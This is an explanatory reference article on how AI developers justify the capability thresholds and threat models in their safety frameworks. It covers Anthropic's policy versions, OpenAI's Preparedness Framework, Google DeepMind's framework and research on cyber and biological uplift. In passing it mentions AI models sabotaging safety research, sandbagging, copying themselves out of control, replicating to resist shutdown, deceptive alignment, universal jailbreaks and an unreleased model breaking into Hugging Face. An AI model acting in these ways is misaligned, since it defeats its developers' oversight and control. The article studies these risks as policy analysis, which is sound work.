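# Where AI developers publish the reasoning behind their threat models

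## What a threat model is and what a full justification would contain

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Most of them test whether a model can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks or automate AI research. For each ability, a company may define a capability threshold in advance, which is the level at which its ordinary precautions are no longer enough. The company sets out its thresholds and planned responses in a standing document called a safety framework. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

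Developers usually state a threshold in a sentence or two. Justifying it takes much more space, because they have to explain why a model at that level is dangerous and a model just below it is not. They spread this argument over several kinds of document, some public and some not.

### The terms

A threat model describes how a specific harm could come about, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and what the AI contributes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) briefly defines threat models as "plausible pathways through which frontier systems may result in catastrophic harm". METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

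A pathway is one sequence of steps within a threat model that leads from AI use, or from the AI's own behaviour, to the harm. A threat model can contain many pathways. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risk across the whole company, sabotage by AI models inside an organisation is one threat model with eight named pathways. These include models deliberately underperforming on safety research and a model copying itself out of the company's control.

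The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, calls threat modelling "systemic risk modelling". Its glossary defines this as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The glossary notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, but the chapter avoids "threat modelling" because it already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

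Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, so a claim about uplift means little without a stated baseline. Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, compared its models with search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's current baseline for biological and chemical weapons is the set of tools available in 2021. A baseline fixed in the past keeps the measured uplift from shrinking just because chatbots have become widely available.

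Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to what others already cause, and absolute risk is the total risk that its systems pose. Anthropic estimates absolute risk by asking how much risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two measures can differ widely, because a developer whose rivals have already released equally dangerous models can report almost no marginal risk, however dangerous its own model is. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

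### Why thresholds, and where they came from

The practice began in September 2023. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, and a week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published the general proposal that Anthropic had drawn on. Both documents credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy with five components: limits (which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe), protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

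METR's main argument for this design was that people could agree on it even if they disagree about AI risk. Someone who expects disaster and someone who thinks the worry is premature can both accept a rule that halts development if tests find a dangerous ability and lets it continue if they do not. The rule also makes a developer decide which protections it needs first. METR said this depends on the tests being accurate enough, and conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

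One of METR's examples shows how a threat model is supposed to produce a threshold. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, so the need for expertise is a barrier for everyone else. A language model that walked people through the laboratory work would make that expertise widely available. METR reasoned that the developer of such a model must prevent users from getting this help and prevent thieves from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, since anyone who has them can get around the restrictions. If the developer cannot keep users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with such abilities until its security improves.

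Anthropic organised its version around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It defined level 2, for its current models, and level 3, and promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. Anthropic wrote that it had yet to determine the threat models for biological weapons, which it would do in consultation with biosecurity experts, and that disagreements about threat models remained. It therefore published the first threshold of this kind before the full argument for it.

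In May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary international commitments to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They agreed that the thresholds should come with an explanation of how they had chosen them and specific examples of intolerable situations. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

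A capability threshold is a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure. A developer can test whether a model answers a virologist's questions, but not how many people will die as a result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit raised the difficulty of translating between capability and risk, and that uncertainty about risk modelling had left developers setting thresholds in diverse ways. A threat model links the two, and without one a reader cannot judge how far a given level of ability is from causing a catastrophe.

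### Seven questions

The Seoul text does not specify what an explanation of a threshold should contain. The rationale checklist below is this reference's own. No company has agreed to it, so a developer does not break a promise just by leaving one of its questions unanswered.

1. Who or what acts: an amateur, a funded group, a state, or the AI system itself?
2. What harm follows, and how large is it?
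3. By which steps does the actor reach it?
4. Which step blocks the harm today?
5. What does the AI add, and at which step?
6. How likely is the harm, with the AI and without it?
7. Why does the threshold sit where it does, and not higher or lower?

Most of these questions come from two existing templates. Anthropic describes its threats under the headings of the threat, the role of AI, the potential magnitude of impact, the likelihood of impact, and why the threat is a priority. Those headings supply the first three questions, the fifth and the sixth. The priority heading does not cover the seventh, because a company can have good reasons to worry about a threat and still set its threshold in the wrong place.

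The EU Code, a voluntary set of commitments, is the better model for the seventh question. The Commission released it in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Signatories commit to developing risk scenarios, modelling the pathways, estimating probability and severity, and then defining measurable risk tiers and justifying how using those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. That last commitment is very close to the seventh question.

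Neither template has a heading for the fourth question, which comes from METR's biology illustration. It deserves its own line because uplift depends on it and test scores don't show which steps hold people back. A model that is superb at a step that never held anyone back adds little danger, while one that is only mediocre at the step where nearly everyone fails may add a great deal.

The answers need not be numbers. Under the Code, an estimate may be a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of probability against impact, or a range of percentages and euros. Words do need a fixed meaning, though, and the second question shows how easily that meaning can change. In 2023 Anthropic defined catastrophic risk by events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its 2026 report, it uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential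 threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that kills five thousand people would meet the first definition but might not meet the second.

### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. Criminals phone people, pretend to be a relative in trouble, and ask for money. They make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, because most people notice the voice is wrong. An AI model that clones voices raises the success rate to 4%.

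The yearly loss is the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the loss per success:

- without the AI: 1,000 × 1% × $50,000 = $500,000
- with the AI: 1,000 × 4% × $50,000 = $2 million

The AI therefore adds $1.5 million a year in losses. Six of the seven questions now have answers. The actor is a fraudster, and the harm is financial and of known size. The steps are choosing a victim, sounding like the relative and collecting the money. Most attempts fail today because the fraudster can't imitate the relative's voice. The AI supplies the voice, which raises the likelihood of success from 1% to 4%.

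The last step is to set the threshold. Suppose the developer will tolerate up to $1 million a year in added losses. Each percentage point of success adds $500,000 a year, so the threshold is two points above the 1% baseline, at 3%. The developer announces that it will add safeguards once callers who use its model succeed 3% of the time. It measures 4% in its tests, so it adds the safeguards.

An outsider who knows the number of attempts, the loss per success, the $1 million tolerance, the 3% threshold and the 4% test result, but not the 1% baseline, cannot tell whether the threshold is right. The announcement would read the same if the true baseline were 2.5% or 0.1%. At 2.5%, a model at the threshold would add only $250,000, and the developer would be acting far earlier than its tolerance requires. At 0.1%, a model at the threshold would add $1.45 million, and the safeguards would arrive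 too late.

Publishing the uplift as a ratio would not fix this, because the added losses also depend on the starting success rate. If a model makes fraud four times as likely to succeed, losses rise from $5,000 to $20,000 when the starting rate is 0.01%, and from $5 million to $20 million when it is 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which favors the developer. If cheap cloning tripled the attempts to 3,000, the losses would reach $6 million at the same 4% success rate. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023, when it listed lower costs and the spread of capabilities, along with new methods of attack, among the ways a model could increase the risk of catastrophe. A test that measures only how well one user performs would miss an increase in attempts.

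The same figures illustrate the difference between marginal and absolute risk. If a rival already sells a cloning tool that gives a 4% success rate, a second tool of equal quality adds no losses, so its marginal risk is zero. If all developers sold such tools, losses would be $1.5 million higher than without AI, which is the absolute risk. Under the rule in Anthropic's 2023 footnote, the second developer would have to count the whole $1.5 million.

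Fraud is easier to estimate because it happens often enough to count. The catastrophes in safety frameworks are rare or have never happened, so the equivalent of the 1% has to come from historical incidents, expert interviews or experiments instead of police records. Readers need to know which of these produced the estimate to decide how much to trust it.

### Where the reasoning appears

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of these answers. Naming the step that blocks a weapon today also tells an attacker where to concentrate. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Answering the fourth and fifth questions carries the most risk of this kind. Answering the seventh carries much less, since a company can usually explain how much risk it tolerates without describing how anyone would cause it.

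The Seoul signatories agreed to be publicly transparent except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to share the more detailed material with trusted actors, including their home governments. Similarly, under the EU Code, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose AI, receives the full documents, and the public may get a summary.

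| Where the reasoning appears | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The thresholds and the planned responses | Anyone, at least in summary |
| Research papers | Analysis of particular threats, and experiments on uplift | Anyone |
| System card, published with a model | One model's abilities, tests and safeguards | Anyone |
| Company-wide Risk Report, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months | Threat models, safeguards and overall risk across all the company's models | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
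| Redacted passages | Detail removed from the public version | The developer's staff and the reviewers it admits |
| Submissions to governments, such as the EU Code's Model Reports | Risk modelling, estimates and the case for release | The authority concerned; sometimes the public, in summary |

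## What the safety frameworks say about their own thresholds

Most developers give only a sentence or two of reasoning for a threshold in their safety frameworks. Some of the most informative reasoning is in footnotes, appendices and lists of changes between versions. Anthropic's policy is the best example, because the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and kept a public record of what it changed each time.

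### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication. In the worst case, such a model could earn money and use it to run copies of itself that people would struggle to shut down. A year later, Anthropic stopped treating this ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards and kept it only as a checkpoint that prompts more testing. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that models at that level would not need the stricter safeguards.

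Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer, measured in model scaling, between the models the company tested and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not yet support a precise one. It admitted at the time that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. The same update replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

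Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives a short reason for its main weapons threshold. The threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. The point about defences helps explain why hacking had no threshold at the time. Anthropic listed hacking as an ability to investigate, and noted that the same abilities might help defenders.

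Anthropic explained in an appendix that it would judge "help" by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers would have funding and up to a year, but would start without specialised expertise. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

In another footnote, Anthropic wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and instead kept a list of weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with groups such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The list is probably closer to what Anthropic's testers looked for than the published sentence, which describes the kind of model the company was worried about.

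Before Anthropic's staff could conclude that a model was below a threshold, Version 2.2 also required them to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models. Anthropic defined these as combinations of actors, attack pathways, bottlenecks in the model's abilities and types of harm, which covers much of the rationale checklist. The staff also had to argue that no threat model outside their tests carried substantial risk. Their findings went into an internal Capability Report, and Anthropic promised to publish a summary without the sensitive details.

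Anthropic revealed part of one threat model when it explained why it had relaxed a safeguard. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It explained that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's refusals, than through theft. The threshold table doesn't include this reasoning. Both the number of people making attempts and how much the model helps each of them matter to this threshold, as in the invented fraud example.

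One of the 2025 thresholds came with a calculation that outsiders can check. It covered AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two average years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, within a single year. To estimate an average year, it multiplied three growth factors:

- 4.2 for the computing power that developers use in training
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements after training

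The three factors multiply to about 35 for an average year. Two such years give 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. It cited published estimates for the first two factors and called the third an informal estimate. If the third factor were 2, an average year would come to about 24 and the threshold would fall to roughly 550. Anthropic did not explain why stronger security becomes necessary at a doubling rather than at a smaller or larger increase.

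### Anthropic's rewrite in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept a table of thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses one. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It now presents the full safeguards for each threshold as recommendations to the whole industry and lists its own plans in a separate column. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had already written that it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections.

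Most of the detailed reasoning now belongs in the Risk Report, where Anthropic must explain how it chooses its threat models, describe them, and assess how much risk remains after its safeguards. The policy describes its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings in two paragraphs. The threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The August 2026 Risk Report covers the same subject in more than sixty pages, including a section in which Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient.

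The policy's 2025 appendix specified a novice with funding, a year to spend and the online resources of 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives none of these details beside the equivalent threshold, but it now requires the weapons to have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The table no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic gives no reason beside it for removing them.

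The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic elsewhere labels CB-2, gained detail instead. Anthropic has defined it in three different ways.

| Version | Who the AI helps | What the AI does | How bad the result could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A moderately resourced state programme, defined as a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists | Brings the team close to a world-class, state-backed one | Not stated |
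| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and use it | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| 3.3 (May 2026), unchanged in 3.4 | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In the current version, the AI must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. Four footnotes explain the terms. One uses COVID-19 as the reference point for the scale of harm. Another describes a well-resourced team as, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. A third sets the baseline as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The last gives hundreds as an example of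 the "small number" of world-leading specialists.

These notes cover more of the rationale checklist than anything else in the table. They specify who acts, how large the harm is, what blocks it today and what the AI would add. Without them, "well-resourced" could mean a small company or a national weapons programme. The baseline also keeps the threshold from drifting. Without it, a team that can already get expert help from a 2026 chatbot would seem to need no specialist. The baseline differs, though, from the one in the 2023 policy, which was search engines and textbooks.

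Anthropic does not estimate how likely such an attack is or explain why it chose hundreds of specialists. It is also hard to tell whether the 2026 revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach. Lowering the harm from "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable" brings more weapons within scope, but the AI must now be capable enough to replace a specialist, not just help one. In the change log, Anthropic says only that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern". The August Risk Report's section on the change is less than a page long.

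Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research, which it revised in April and again in July 2026. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI abilities. Doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring two normal years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

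The July revision dealt with a harder case. AI tools might be speeding up research a great deal while something else, such as slower growth in computing power, holds it back, so that overall progress looks steady. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the steady trend might simply continue. It wants to catch the point at which AI progress begins to feed on itself, and it admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". The current threshold has two alternative tests:

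- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant AI contributions, and automation is a plausible main cause.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the Risk Report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for its newest model, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold for AI research doubling the pace of progress. The next day, in a filing to US securities regulators quoted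 in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had met that threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. But the definition of the threshold was not enough on its own to determine whether Anthropic had met it.

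### OpenAI

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework graded risk from low to critical in four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy) and gave a short rationale for the levels. For example, OpenAI justified the critical level for cybersecurity by arguing that attackers could exploit flaws nobody else knew about, and that defenders would respond too slowly to prevent the harm.

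In version 2, released in April 2025, OpenAI cut most of the reasoning beside each threshold to a sentence or so about the harm. It explained more fully how it decides which areas to track. An area must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
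- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not cause it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement on the list. It removed persuasion, which it said it would handle through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. The requirement that a danger be measurable is more debatable, because the size of a danger does not depend on whether anyone can test for it. OpenAI partly allowed for this with a second list of research categories, for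 areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria.

The criteria explain why OpenAI tracks an area, but not why it set each threshold within that area where it did. OpenAI relies on threat models for that and says it develops and maintains one for each tracked area, but the framework does not include them. The high threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies the actor (a novice with a basic technical background), the baseline (the tools of 2021) and the harm (more frequent attacks with known agents). The framework does not specify which steps novices currently fail at or how likely an attack is.

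In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI is looking to "evolve" the framework, which suggests a less drastic change than a rewrite.

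OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to the company's post on the 2025 update. It explained that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. This description is clearer than the framework's, but it does not explain why the threshold is set at "many" systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organised the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished rewriting the framework.

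### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and explains how the company derives them. The company first identifies the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them.

The framework sets its threshold at the minimum capability a model needs to complete a path to harm, which directly explains why the threshold sits where it does. But outsiders cannot check this explanation without seeing the paths, and the framework does not describe them in any detail. The method also treats danger as beginning at a point, while many threats grow gradually as a model gets better at helping.

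Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a rationale for each level. For amateurs and biological weapons, Google DeepMind argued that a lack of knowledge keeps non-experts from obtaining and misusing many dangerous agents, and that a model could supply that knowledge. This rationale identifies the actor, what blocks the harm and what the AI adds. But it assumes that lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, and readers cannot weigh that against other explanations, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill.

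In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended a level of security for each threshold and gave its reasons. It recommended strong protection for a model that could automate AI research because a thief with enough computing power could use the model to quickly reach much more dangerous abilities. It also added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately works against its developers while appearing to cooperate.

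Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework five months earlier, and Anthropic had said in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it did not yet understand the risk well enough to include it. The companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagree because they have different rules for what belongs in a framework. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, added a further set of levels called Tracked Capability Levels.

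The developers also disagree about how much faster AI progress must become before it is dangerous. Anthropic's threshold is twice the rate of progress without significant help from AI. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. OpenAI's critical level requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. None of the three developers justifies its multiple in its framework.

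### Meta and the other developers

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and described its approach as "outcomes-led". Meta first listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, including the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, fraud on a scale that causes widespread economic damage, and the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with little skill. It then named threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and considered which abilities each would require.

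Meta's framework bases its thresholds on threat scenarios. If a model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk, the model reaches the critical level and Meta would stop development. If a model provides significant uplift but does not enable a whole scenario, the risk is high and Meta would not release it. This connects the thresholds to harm more directly than a general description of ability would. The scenarios show which disasters and actors Meta feared and, in outline, how the harm might happen.

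The word "uniquely" makes the critical level hard to reach. In the invented fraud example, 1% of attempts succeed without AI, so a voice-cloning model could not uniquely enable the fraud and would count as high risk at most, even if it quadrupled the losses. Meta published no probability estimates that would show how much danger falls between the two levels.

Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia also have frameworks, which were among the twelve METR compared in December 2025. Microsoft and Amazon use the common form of short descriptions of dangerous abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI or AI research. xAI relies more on test results. One of its criteria, that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, measures whether the safeguards work rather than how dangerous the model would be without them. Nvidia scores risk based on a model's abilities, intended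 use and degree of autonomy.

METR's comparison shows that many companies worry about the same things and that some of their thresholds are almost interchangeable. This agreement is weak evidence that the thresholds are right, because the companies did not choose them independently. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had based its priorities partly on conversations with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, as well as on commissioned research, expert discussions and forecasts.

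### The complaint and the reply

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, called the update a step backwards. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, which make it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments. Later changes give the complaint some support. Anthropic has since redefined its novel-weapons threshold twice and its research threshold several times, often with a one-line explanation.

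Other critics care more about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin's wider criticism with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic takes some risks seriously, but they do not help an outsider judge whether new evidence or commercial pressure led to a particular change in the policy.

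Anthropic bases its case for flexible policies partly on experience. In its first year under the original version, it ran one round of tests three days late and found that some of its detailed rules did not suit the tests it wanted to run, so it concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in advance, in much detail, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards proved too rigid. It also wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures, and it hopes the recommendations will become more specific over time.

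Tests and safeguards go out of date quickly, which is a good reason not to fix them years in advance but a much weaker reason to leave out the justification. A better test does not change which actor a company fears, what harm it wants to prevent or how much risk it will accept. The justification would not have to be long either, since the four footnotes on novel weapons fit into a few lines.

Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make the case for their systems' safety and whether the arguments are good enough. It would like national regulators to do this eventually, and suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments on a voluntary basis in the meantime.

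## Research papers that carry the underlying threat analysis

Some of the reasoning missing from the frameworks appears in papers by the developers' own staff. The most detailed is about hacking. Google DeepMind's framework describes its cyber threshold in one sentence, as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), whose eight authors all work at Google DeepMind, sets out which attacks they studied, which stages hold attackers back, and what a model might change at those stages.

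### Pricing an attack stage by stage

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make attacks much cheaper. An expert can take months to find a flaw that nobody else knows about, so usually only well-funded groups can afford attacks that need one. If AI did part of this work, more people could afford them. To track the change, the researchers propose repeatedly pricing a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI improves, as statisticians do with a basket of goods to measure inflation.

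"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. One of its main sources records how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, Google's AI model. The paper also uses breach records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and a public database of major cyber incidents. From this evidence, it selects types of attack that are common, do serious damage and stand to benefit from AI.

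The paper narrows its analysis to seven types of attack, including phishing, malware, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, and attacks on previously unknown flaws. It divides attacks into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The model runs from reconnaissance, when attackers study the target, to their final objective, such as stealing data.

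Next they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time and money. They chose thirteen high-impact attacks since 2010, including NotPetya and SolarWinds, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. For each stage of an attack, an expert estimated how many days a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, and how much the specialist would spend on things like hardware. Each expert assessed two attacks, so seven attacks received two estimates and six received one. When two experts had assessed the same attack, they compared their reasoning and could revise their estimates. For the other six attacks, a second expert commented on the estimate.

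The paper converts days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and counts a stage as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total cost. Assuming 250 working days a year, one day costs $2,000. In a $500,000 attack, a stage is therefore a bottleneck if it costs at least $50,000, or 25 days of work.

The most common bottleneck was weaponization, in which attackers prepare the malicious code or message. It exceeded the 10% threshold in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance exceeded it in seven and accounted for 19%. The published averages for the seven stages add up to about 100%, so they probably cover all thirteen attacks, not only those where a stage was a bottleneck. The sample is small enough that one attack can distort an average. The final stage cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it.

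"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" uses the bottlenecks it identifies in cyberattacks to choose its tests, 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside testing company. An experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash solved eleven, and did better at avoiding detection (40% success) than at exploiting vulnerabilities (6%). The paper concludes that the AI of early 2025 mostly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. It also concludes that developers were testing exploitation heavily and neglecting other stages, such as evading detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in. Its review of earlier tests includes Meta's CyberSecEval 3, which studied people using a model as an assistant but, according to the paper, still covered only some stages.

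### From a cost to a threshold

The paper answers several questions on the rationale checklist that Google DeepMind's framework leaves open, including what the steps in an attack are, which of them hold attackers back and where AI would help. It does not explain where the threshold should be. The method was meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model, but the paper reports success rates and a chart of potential savings instead, and does not propose a score at which safeguards should begin.

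By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, if AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and a budget for 100 attacks would pay for about 156. Whether the extra 56 would be a catastrophe depends on how much damage each one does. The paper considers damage in choosing which attacks to study, but does not combine it with the cost figures.

The choice of attacker also affects the result. A median Google specialist can complete every stage given enough time, so AI saves that person money. A novice may fail at a stage no matter how long they spend on it, so AI could take them from no successful attacks to some, which an estimate of an expert's costs would miss. This matters because, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), most thresholds are about less skilled attackers. Google DeepMind's one-sentence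 threshold does not specify an attacker, so it could cover both novices and experts.

The misuse records are also limited to what attackers tried with the AI they had, on a service Google could observe, so they probably miss groups that run models on their own computers. A bottleneck protects less when attackers have a substitute for the difficult step. In the invented fraud example, a caller who cannot imitate a relative's voice could send a text message instead.

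### Biological weapons: information or laboratory skill

OpenAI's public analysis of biological threats began with access to information and later gave more attention to laboratory skill. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) distinguished between the risk that a model gives more people access to known threats and the risk that it helps create new ones. OpenAI tested for the first risk because the models of the time were best at pulling together existing text.

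OpenAI's study had 100 participants: 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the rest GPT-4 as well. It divided the making of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and every participant completed one written research task for each stage. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks. The graders did not know who had used the model. OpenAI withheld the list of tasks and the full scoring guide as information hazards.

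On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged, so it doesn't rule out a smaller uplift.

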